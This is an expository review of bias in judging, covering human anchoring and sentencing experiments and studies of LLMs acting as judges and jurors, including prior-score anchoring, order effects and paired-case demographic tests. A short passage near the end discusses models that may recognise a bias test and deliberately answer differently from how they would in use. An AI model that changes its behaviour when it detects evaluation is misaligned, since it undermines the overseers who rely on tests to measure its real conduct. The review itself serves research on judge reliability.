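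Rates of rare events are especially sensitive to how harshly a judge scores. If alignment scores followed a bell curve and coherence made no difference, GPT-OSS scoring only about 0.3 standard deviations higher than GPT-4o would reduce the rate from 9.85 to 5.75 percent. A shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce Llama's rate. A small difference in average score can therefore nearly halve a misalignment rate. If harshness fully explained the differences between the judges' rates, setting a separate threshold for each judge would remove them.

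The rates alone can't show whether those thresholds would also make the judges flag the same answers. The comparison includes its author's hand labels for 100 answers, mostly ones that the judges disagreed about or that lay close to a threshold. By these labels, most of the answers that GPT-4o flagged were misaligned, but it missed other misaligned answers, and GPT-OSS and Llama flagged fewer than GPT-4o did. One person's labels for the hardest cases can't establish the true rate, but they suggest that all three judges were too lenient by that person's standard. If so, averaging the judges' scores would not have corrected the error.

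## Anchoring experiments

Anchoring experiments hold the case fixed, as the panel studies do, but vary a number that the judge sees before answering, such as the sentence a prosecutor demands or the score an earlier judge gave. Psychologists call this number an anchor. Researchers assign it at random, so only the anchor or chance can explain a difference in average answers between groups that saw different anchors.

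Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe the classic version, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. A wheel of fortune showed either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Their average estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. The anchoring index expresses this shift as a fraction of the gap between the anchors:

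index = (average answer after high anchor − average answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchor did. Many papers instead report Cohen's d, which divides the shift in answers by their standard deviation within the groups. A small shift can therefore produce a large d if participants within each group agree closely.

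### Sentencing demands from students and dice

Englich and Mussweiler applied the design to criminal sentencing in 2001. In one of their experiments, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience sentenced the offender in a fictitious rape case. A computer science student in the role of prosecutor had demanded either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, so the index was a little over a third.

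An experienced judge might still suspect that the student's figure had some basis. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tried to rule this out in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), and Englich describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). Judges and prosecutors at a training conference read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for three or nine months on probation and were told in the instructions that the number was random. In another experiment, junior lawyers set the demand by throwing dice, which were loaded to give a three or a nine, and wrote the result on their questionnaires. Although 79 percent of these lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision, the group that threw a nine gave longer sentences.

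These experiments were small. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), list the sample and effect sizes. Converting their published intervals to the scale of Cohen's d gives the last column:

| Participants | Source of the number | Sample | Cohen's d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judges (2001) | Prosecutor | 19 | 1.58 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
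| Trial judges with 15 years' experience (2001) | Computer science student | 16 | 0.92 | −0.3 to 2.2 |
| Legal professionals (2006) | Journalist's question | 42 | 0.83 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Judges and prosecutors (2006) | Number described as random | 39 | 0.71 | 0.02 to 1.4 |
| Junior lawyers (2006) | Loaded dice | 52 | 0.80 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

The 8-month difference comes from only 16 judges, and its interval includes zero. All five effects are in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them alone, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than these figures.

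Participants in these experiments also had to say whether the demand was too high or too low before they passed sentence, which real judges don't have to do. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that people might move towards the anchor just to stay consistent with their first answer. They cite a 2005 experiment by Englich in which a spectator shouted either "Give him five years" or "Set him free". The effect disappeared when participants didn't have to evaluate the suggestion. Across the legal literature, however, Bystranowski and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments with and without the comparison question.

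### How well the effect holds up

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average d was 0.58 when the comparison group saw no anchor, and 0.91 when one group saw a high anchor and the other a low one. A statistical correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced these figures to 0.40 and 0.62. The researchers caution that such corrections perform poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it probably does here.

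An effect size of d = 0.62 between two groups of equal size accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in their answers, far less than the 38 percent of disagreement due to judges' overall harshness in the 1979 survey. Anchors can move an individual sentence by months, but they probably explain only a modest share of the disparity between judges.

Legal training offers little protection against anchoring. Legal professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople in studies with a control group (0.49 versus 0.64) and in studies without one (0.84 versus 0.94), but chance could explain the differences. Englich reports that experienced judges' sentences were as biased as those of junior lawyers, and that the main difference was that the judges felt more certain of them.

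The evidence is weakest for numbers that participants know to be random, the feature that made the dice experiment famous. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis covering 2,601 effects from all fields, found a large average effect of 0.825 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. But it found that the effect was smaller or even absent for random numbers and when participants had incentives to be accurate. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, included a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, which also compared high with low anchors and found that the effect depended on the kind of anchor.

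The dice experiment appears to have no direct replication. The ordinary anchoring effect replicated strongly in a large 2014 project. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce Mussweiler and Englich's more surprising finding that people anchor on numbers flashed too briefly to notice.

Researchers disagree about whether irrelevant anchors had an effect in a 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich. Imhoff and Nickolaus write that they had none, while Bystranowski and colleagues calculated an effect size of d = 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones. Relevant anchors had more influence on either reading, so the findings about real prosecutors' demands are better supported than those about dice.

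### When the defence also names a number

Real sentencing hearings usually include two demands, one from the prosecution and one from the defence. German prosecutors normally speak first, and earlier researchers suspected that this disadvantaged the defence because the first number would carry more weight. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this with 475 German law students, far more than in the original courtroom experiments. The students read a file on a man who had killed his partner's lover with a blow from a glass bottle. The researchers varied the two demands and their order, and did not ask the students to evaluate either number before sentencing.

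| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89 months | 88 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 103 months | 103 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 85 months | 86 months |

The order of the demands made almost no difference. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37. A defence lawyer can therefore offset a high demand from the prosecution with a low one. Speaking first may still be an advantage, because Englich found that defence lawyers move their own demands towards the prosecutor's. Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed both demands in advance, so their experiment excludes this influence.

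The demands also affected how much the students disagreed. When the prosecution spoke first, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 months with demands of 105 and 75 months, but 31 months with demands of 153 and 27. The two pairs have the same midpoint, and the average sentences were not reliably different. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students started from the higher number and others from the lower one. The wider gap may also have made a broader range of sentences seem acceptable. Anchors can therefore make judges disagree more, as well as bias them in the same direction, and two lawyers with similar demands could make a group of judges look more consistent than it otherwise would.

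### Earlier scores in an LLM judge's prompt

Language models often judge work that another model, or the same model, has already scored. For example, a developer might have a judge score an answer, send the answer back for revision if the score is too low, and include the old score in the judge's next prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether including the earlier score changes the judgment.

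They prepared 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one competent but unexceptional answer to each, and these texts never changed. Eight other models scored them from 0 to 5 under written criteria, with 4 or more counting as acceptance. Each model saw each text in three kinds of prompt:

- The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and the criteria.
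- The revision prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- The anchored prompt added the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

The prior scores were all below 4 because accepted answers would not normally return for another round. With 100 calls for every combination of model, text, prompt and four temperature settings, the total was 192,000 attempted calls, of which 185,271 produced usable scores. The table compares the anchored prompt with the plain one:

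| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
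| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, though two of these shifts were tiny. The last two changes in acceptance could be due to chance. Acceptance depends on how many scores lie close to 4, so Qwen's rate fell almost three times as far as Llama 3.2's after a similar change in score. Within the Llama family, susceptibility did not consistently rise or fall with size. The smallest model's scores shifted most and the middle one's least. The average shift was 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for each of the other subjects.

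A ceiling effect cannot fully explain the drop in scores. Many scores were near 5 and had more room to fall than to rise, so Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 pairs of model and task with a plain average of at least 3 but below 4.5. Fifty of these averages also fell, and the mean change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

More seriously, comparing the anchored prompt with the revision prompt cannot isolate the effect of the prior score, because the prompts also differ in attempt number and layout. A judge told that an answer is on its fourth attempt might mark it down even without seeing a prior score. A further prompt with the anchored prompt's layout and an irrelevant number would help isolate the effect.

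### A shift that the index can miss

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested whether a lower prior score produced a lower judgment. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the anchored prompt. The probability that its score began with a 4 rose from 7 percent to almost 100 percent, but hardly changed as the prior score went from 1.0 to 3.9. The anchoring effect seemed to depend on the presence of the added information and very little on the prior score's value. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed no clear response.

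The anchoring index would be close to zero in such a case because it only compares one anchor with another. An experiment without a plain prompt would not detect the drop. For the same reason, the courtroom experiments that compared only high and low demands cannot show whether hearing any demand at all makes sentences harsher.

GPT-4.1 did respond to the size of the prior score on a different task, a summary, on which the researchers tried two remedies. One instruction told the model to analyse each criterion step by step. The other told it to disregard prior scores and revision information. The slope in the last column is the average change in the model's score for each extra point in the prior score, which makes it equivalent to the anchoring index:

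| Instruction | Plain prompt | Anchored prompt | Change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning to disregard | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step analysis made both measures worse. The warning removed the influence of the number's size, but the total drop was no smaller than before. Anyone who checked only the slope would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked. These results come from one model and one text, so they show that the remedies can fail, but not how often. When the judge doesn't need the old score, leaving it out of the prompt is simpler and more certain to work.

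### Wrong labels on real messages

The researchers then used 441 messages from a commercial system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had classified 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly.

GPT-4.1 re-examined the 222 errors. It corrected 21.6 percent of them with the plain prompt, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included the earlier wrong label. It repeated the earlier error in 65.8 percent of cases with the plain prompt and in 81.5 percent with the label. GPT-4.1 did not see Llama's answer in the plain prompt, so the two models shared many mistakes even without anchoring.

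The researchers invented a wrong earlier label for each of the 219 messages that Llama had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3 percent with the plain prompt to 68.5 percent with the invented label. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly with the plain prompt, 17 changed to the invented label. Step-by-step analysis again gave no clear protection. The warning worked better here than on the summary. When it was included, accuracy was 74.4 percent both with and without the invented label, although the interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. A developer would therefore have to test a warning on the actual task before relying on it.

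### When an earlier number should count

A judge may have good reason to move towards a suggested number. A prosecutor has read the file and knows what courts usually impose, so a demand may contain useful information. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that their students may have treated both lawyers as knowledgeable colleagues.

In the simplest case, two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors. If the judge's own estimate has error variance v and the earlier number has error variance u, the most accurate combination gives the earlier number a weight of

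v ÷ (v + u)

Two equally reliable estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.36 would be right if the earlier number's error variance were about 1.8 times the judge's own. If the number came from a dice roll, the right weight would be zero. The same index can therefore reflect good reasoning in one experiment and error in another, depending on where the number came from and what the participants knew about it.

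The dice experiment is a demanding test of rationality because the lawyers had every reason to know that the number was worthless. The prior-score experiment is a less demanding test because its prompts presented random scores as genuine earlier evaluations. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore describe their result as a failure of independence and do not claim that the models knowingly followed random values. However, even a genuine score for an earlier draft would be weak evidence of the quality of a much-improved revision. Developers can also supply scored examples on purpose to teach a judge the scale.

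Independence matters most when someone plans to combine the judgments. Suppose one judge rates an incident 2 for severity and a second would rate it 8 without seeing the first score. If the second judge sees the 2 and gives it a weight of 0.3, the second rating becomes 6.2. The average is then 4.1 instead of 5, and the first judge's opinion has counted for 65 percent of the result. The gap between the ratings has also shrunk from 6 points to 4.2, so the judges appear to agree more than they do. Collecting both scores before either judge sees the other's avoids this and still allows them to discuss the incident afterward.

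It also matters whether an anchor changes the perceived severity or only the penalty. In a study by Chapman and Bornstein that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, larger demands for compensation led to larger awards without changing how badly people thought the plaintiff had been hurt. One explanation is that the demand affects how people convert harm into dollars. Mussweiler and colleagues instead favour the theory that people consider whether the anchor could be right and so think of facts that support it, which could change their view of the case itself. If the first explanation is correct, a scale with fixed ends should somewhat reduce the anchor's effect. The meta-analysis found no consistent sign of this, as anchors clearly affected answers on both open and closed scales.

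### The order of the evidence

A judge's answer can also depend on the order in which the same facts appear. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, on average, they also had to give a rating after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials under the basic instructions. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 120 legal professionals and laypeople:

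| Judge and procedure | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | +0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | +0.23 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | +1.77 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | +0.60 |

All three models gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, the newer model. These raw averages give only a rough estimate of its size, because the program chose cases at random and the cases differed greatly in how guilty the defendants seemed. The effect remained clear after the researchers adjusted for differences between cases.

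Asking for an early rating strengthened the last passage's influence on people, but it raised GPT-4o's final ratings whichever passage came first. Anchoring on its own first answer can't easily explain this, because a model that has read only the passage suggesting innocence should give a low first rating, which would then pull the final rating down. When that passage came first, GPT-4o's final rating was instead 1.27 points higher than when it gave only one rating.

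Bessis and colleagues also tried telling the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully or to be ready to justify their answers. Only the request for careful reasoning reliably reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by about 0.3 points, and the effect remained substantial. A platform can prevent disparity due to order by always presenting evidence in the same sequence, but every case would still be biased towards whatever comes last. Running each case in both orders and averaging the ratings would give the orders equal weight, but it would require twice as many runs.

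### Testing a harm rating directly

None of these model experiments showed a judge a random severity score or a prosecutor's demand before asking it to rate harm or choose a sentence. The compliance messages come closest because one of their labels marks prohibited content, but a label doesn't show how far a severity rating would move.

A direct test could use logs such as Apollo's, with four versions of the prompt: no number, an irrelevant number in the same layout, a low earlier severity score and a high one. Comparing the first two would show whether adding a number changes the ratings, and comparing the last two would give the anchoring index. If GPT-4.1's slope of 0.27 on the summary task also applied to severity, earlier scores of 2 and 8 would produce ratings about 1.6 points apart for the same log. High scores need testing as much as low ones, because Kapetanovic and colleagues used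 no prior score above 3.99, and a model that readily lowers its ratings after seeing a colleague's low score may not raise them as readily after seeing a high one.

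## Cases that differ in one irrelevant fact

Anchoring experiments add a number to the prompt. A paired-case test instead changes a fact about the case that should make no difference, such as the defendant's sex. Researchers prepare two versions of each case, have the judge decide them separately, and subtract:

gap = penalty in the changed version − penalty in the original version

The average gap over many cases estimates the systematic disparity between the two groups. If a harsh judge adds a year to every sentence, the year cancels out in the subtraction. The effects of the facts both versions share cancel out too.

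The test therefore measures something other than disagreement between judges. Suppose two judges sentence four defendants in months, each described once as a man and once as a woman:

| Case | Judge A, man | Judge A, woman | Judge B, man | Judge B, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 12 | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Fraud | 24 | 26 | 27 | 22 |
| Burglary | 36 | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Robbery | 48 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
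| Average | 30 | 32 | 30 | 30 |

Judge A gives these answers every time. If a court sent every case to A, it would have no level, pattern or occasion differences, but women would always serve two months longer than men for the same crime. Judge B is less predictable, but B's gaps average zero, though with only four cases that could be luck.

A crossed study with one version of each case misses any error that all the judges share, so it would miss A's habit if every judge had it.

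### Chinese judgments with one sentence changed

*LLMs on Trial* applies this test to 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Its legal experts chose 65 features, called labels, with 161 possible values in total. The labels range from the defendant's sex to the judge's religion and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each label, the researchers found or wrote a sentence stating the fact ("Defendant is male") and swapped in the alternatives, producing 177,100 versions. They prompted each model to act as a judge, to assume that any sentencing factor not mentioned did not exist, and to answer in months.

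The researchers calculated three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when the label changes, in either direction. Both judges in the example above would score 100 percent.
- Bias is an average gap in one direction. A regression estimates it by comparing versions of the same judgment, using the logarithm of the sentence. A label counts as biased if its p-value is below 0.1.
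- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real court's for one group than for another. If the court gave 150 months, a model that gives men 100 and women 200 is biased but equally inaccurate for both.

Fifteen models ran at temperature 0. Changing a label altered the sentence in 7.5 to 59 percent of judgments, depending on the model, and each model had between 12 and 39 biased labels. Some of these are false alarms, because 96 comparisons at a threshold of 0.1 would produce about ten by chance. The researchers calculated how likely each model's total would be if every result were random, and 14 of the 15 models had clearly more biased labels than chance would explain. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true, and it doesn't show which of a model's biased labels are false alarms.

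Most of the significant gaps were between 1 and 14 percent of the sentence, or between 11 days and five months on a three-year term. According to the paper, models that respond to the defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently, as earlier research found in courts. Its detailed results point the other way. Of the nine models listed with a significant effect, six gave women longer sentences:

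| Model | Change for a woman on a 36-month sentence |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +4.2 months |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.1 months |
| Mistral NeMo | +3.0 months |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +2.8 months |
| GLM-4 Flash | +2.1 months |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +1.5 months |
| GLM-4 | −1.0 months |
| Phi-4 | −1.1 months |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.6 months |

The two Qwen models come from the same developer, but their sex disparities go in opposite directions, so which sex fared worse would depend on which model a court used.

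These gaps are small compared with the models' overall errors. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219 percent. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 percent, so the largest percentage errors must have come from sentences that were too long. The real judgments can't serve as a human benchmark for the gaps, because each court sentenced only one version of its defendant.

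### Why less consistent models showed less bias

More inconsistent models tended to have fewer biased labels. The correlation across the 15 models was −0.62, but it depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had the highest inconsistency (59 percent) and the fewest biased labels (12). Without it, the correlation is −0.34, which could easily be due to chance.

Changing the temperature gives better evidence because it compares each model with itself. When the researchers raised Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 1, its inconsistency rose from 17 to 77 percent and its biased labels fell from 39 to 12. The other models tested at both temperatures generally changed in the same way.

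One explanation, which the researchers also suggest, is that randomness hides bias. A gap counts as significant only if it is large compared with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual gaps divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Suppose a model gives one group sentences 2 percent longer on average, and the test has 1,100 pairs:

| Standard deviation of individual gaps | Standard error | Average gap in standard errors |
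|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

The test would detect the gap in the first row and probably miss it in the second, although the group is treated equally badly in both.

Randomness can also actually shrink a gap. Suppose a model is choosing between sentences of 36 and 48 months, and it gives 36 months a probability of 51 percent for a man and 49 percent for a woman. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier sentence, so the woman gets 12 months more. At temperature 1 it picks each sentence in proportion to its probability, and the average gap is only about a quarter of a month. Individual defendants would still get sentences a year apart, but mostly because of chance rather than sex.

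Comparing the average gaps at both temperatures, with their confidence intervals, would distinguish these explanations, which counting significant labels can't do. The inconsistency figures also need a baseline, because at temperature 1 many sentences would change even if the researchers submitted the same version twice. Part of Phi-4's 77 percent therefore has nothing to do with the labels.

*LLMs on Trial* also finds that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed bias on more labels. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off, in which a model that learns the patterns of real judgments also learns the courts' biases. Scatter in a model's sentences could produce the same correlation, because it makes the model less accurate and its gaps harder to detect. LFM 40B had the largest average error of the 15 models and the fewest biased labels.

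### Sexual orientation

The 2026 study *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The gap was concentrated in scenarios that made sexual orientation prominent. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap but did not remove it. No model mentioned sexual orientation in its explanation, so a reviewer could not have detected the gap by reading the explanations alone.

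The direction of the disparity may not hold for other models or legal systems. In *LLMs on Trial*, three models gave homosexual defendants sentences about 1 to 4 percent longer than heterosexual defendants, and a fourth gave them sentences about 3 percent shorter.

Evidence about human judges points towards harsher treatment of gay men, but it is much less direct. Rolfe (2025), in *Bias in Sentencing Men for Sexual Offenses Against Minors*, studied 380 men imprisoned for these offences. When the victim was aged 14 to 17, the median minimum sentence was 30 years if the victim was male and 15 if the victim was female. The men came from a convenience sample and had committed different crimes, so other facts could explain some or all of the gap. The victim's sex is also only a rough guide to how a court saw the offender's orientation.

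### Mock jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison with humans. It repeated a 2023 mock-jury experiment by Fraser and colleagues with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial in 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the delay before the report. Each model judged each version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in all.

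The table gives odds ratios for a guilty verdict. The odds are the number of guilty verdicts divided by the number of not-guilty ones, and a ratio of 1 means the change had no effect.

| Change | Odds ratio, models | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.58 | More guilty verdicts |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 | No robust effect |
| Five accusers instead of one | 18.16 | More guilty verdicts |
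| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 | No robust effect |

If 34 percent of Black defendants in a group of cases were found guilty, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean that about 45 percent of white defendants were. The change of job shifted the probability of guilt by only about one point on the 0 to 100 scale, and the extra accusers shifted it by about 14.

The models' guilt ratings varied far less than people's, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points compared with 22 to 32. Like people, the models still tended to judge the white defendant more harshly. The reporting delay also affected the models' ratings, though it did not affect people's.

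An average gap can also miss disparity that depends on who is judging. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different ideological profiles and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient towards those who shared it. If one juror adds two years for a background and another takes two years off for the same background, the average gap is zero, but the defendant's sentence still depends on which juror decides. Researchers can detect this by calculating the gap separately for each juror.

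### Victims, employers and experts

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested two biases known from research on people. The virtuous victim effect is a tendency to rate people as more moral because someone has wronged them. In the halo effect, a trait such as prestige influences an unrelated judgment. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered each version about ten times:

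| Changed fact | Measure | Gap, models | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate broke the student's iPad | Student's moral character, 9-point scale | +0.5 to +1.9 points | +0.5 points |
| Prestigious employer in a discrimination case | Compensation | 1.6 to 3.1 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Prison term | −3 to +13 months | +8 months |
| Expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale | +0.1 to +0.6 points | +1.5 points |

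The models' halo effects were mostly smaller than people's, while their virtuous victim effect was as large or larger. But each row is based on a single invented case, and the results varied widely. Gemini's compensation awards alone ranged from $20 million to $325 million. With ten runs per version, differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

Liu also tested whether models rate a sexual assault victim less favorably if the victim had at first consented to intimacy. People rated such a victim 0.9 points lower than one who had never consented. Only the two versions of ChatGPT 5 answered both scenarios. Both gave each victim 9.0, the highest possible score, so the scale could have hidden a difference between the two victims. The other models refused to answer at least one scenario, and refusals can distort a paired test if a model refuses one version more often than the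 other.

### A stolen phone and many comparisons

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, wrote a Polish indictment for the theft of a smartphone from a shop and changed the defendant's name and sex, birthplace, or education. The average sentences for women and men were:

| Model | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.6 months | 8.9 months | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 months | 6.0 months | 0.18 |
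| Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 months | 5.0 months | 0.67 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months for the same theft, so even its gap of 2.3 months could be due to chance. The only significant gender difference was in the length of Llama's suspended sentences, which averaged 20.9 months for women and 23.4 months for men (p = 0.012).

The birthplace experiment illustrates how making many comparisons risks false positives. It had four groups (women and men born in Warsaw or elsewhere), three models and two kinds of penalty, which makes 36 comparisons between pairs of groups. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make about two of them significant. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0014. Gemma gave women born in Africa or the Middle East 2.4 months and women born in Warsaw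 4.5 months, with a p-value of 0.006, so this difference would not be significant after the correction. Some of Llama's results would be, but the published birthplace figures for Llama and Mixtral are almost identical, which suggests a copying error.

Struniawski and colleagues think their results broadly match the inequalities in real courts. Gemma's results on birthplace don't match those inequalities well, because Gemma was more lenient towards foreign-born defendants, while the American research the paper cites found harsher sentences for Black and Hispanic defendants in property crimes.

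### Who decides that a fact is irrelevant

A paired test can detect that a fact changes the penalty, but someone has to decide whether it should. *LLMs on Trial* bases that decision on Chinese law. For example, it leaves out bribery cases when varying the defendant's occupation, because a public official's job is part of that crime. It also excludes defendants under 18 or over 75, whose age the law takes into account.

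Other labels are harder to classify. Many models gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case or when the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial. Neither fact makes the crime worse, but higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model may treat the court as evidence that the crime was more serious. That inference is reasonable when predicting a sentence, but it is a mistake when imposing one because the file already contains the facts of the crime.

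The number of accusers in the mock trial raises a similar problem. Sun and colleagues treat its effect as bias, and most legal systems restrict evidence of other offences because it can prejudice a jury. But five independent accusations are some evidence of guilt. The doctor who steals from patients has arguably betrayed more trust than the receptionist, so the eight extra months people gave the doctor may not be an error. Using the gap in people's sentences as the benchmark avoids deciding whether that gap is an error, but a model then scores well for ignoring a fact that perhaps should count.

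Operators who use LLM judges to rate harm also need to decide which facts are irrelevant. An operator might decide that a company's name should never affect the severity rating of a log its agent produced, and could test this by swapping the name. A user's age can be relevant, because the same message can be more harmful if it is addressed to a child.

### Names and other hidden cues

Researchers often signal race or sex through a name, which is more realistic than stating it outright. But names also suggest age, class and region. If a test uses only one name per group, the model's reaction to that name looks like a reaction to the group.

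*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four open-weight models on six invented medical cases, stating race and sex in some versions and implying them by a name in others. No gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. The paper recommends using several names per group and reporting a noise floor, meaning how much the answers differ when nothing has changed.

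They also recommend reporting the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect. Without this figure, a reader can't tell whether a test found no gap because the judge is fair or because the test was too small. The smallest gap that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, is about 2.8 times the standard error. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 6 months, 50 pairs can reliably detect an average gap of about 2.4 months, but detecting an average gap of half a month takes more than 1,100 pairs.

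Text can still hint at a person's identity after names and stated identities are removed. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, although the text never mentioned race. A platform that deletes users' names before an LLM judge reads their messages would leave their dialect in place.

### Models that recognise the test

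A model may also answer differently if it can tell what the researchers are looking for. Sun and colleagues showed each model two transcripts side by side that differed in one fact and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. GPT-4o and o1 showed no racial bias in this comparison, though both had rated the white defendant as more likely to be guilty when they saw one transcript at a time. Claude mostly refused to choose. The models could have noticed that only race had changed without recognising a test. The side-by-side comparison missed a difference in ratings that would matter in practice, because a judge sees one defendant at a time.

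The separate runs also contained a hint, because before giving a verdict the models answered nine questions, including one about how worried they were about appearing racist. An earlier pilot with GPT-4o and Claude left out these questions and still found harsher judgments of white defendants, so the questions can't have created that result, although they may have changed its size.

Some sentences in *LLMs on Trial* are also conspicuous because a Chinese judgment does not normally state that the presiding judge is bisexual or has no savings. A model might react to the oddity of such a sentence as well as its content, or detect the experiment and deliberately ignore the sentence. Adding an equally odd but neutral sentence to both versions would help to separate these effects. Liu changed the names, contexts and amounts in published vignettes so that models could not repeat remembered answers,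 but this does not disguise the purpose of the question. Placing the changed fact among the ordinary details of a long, realistic file disguises the purpose better and is closer to what a model would read in use.

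## Court records before and after sentencing guidelines

Court records contain real sentences, but no two defendants are alike, so one judge's longer sentences may just reflect worse crimes. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over hundreds of cases, each judge in a courthouse should receive about the same mix of grave and minor crimes. If one judge's sentences are still much longer on average, the cause is either chance or something that depends on which judge has the case.

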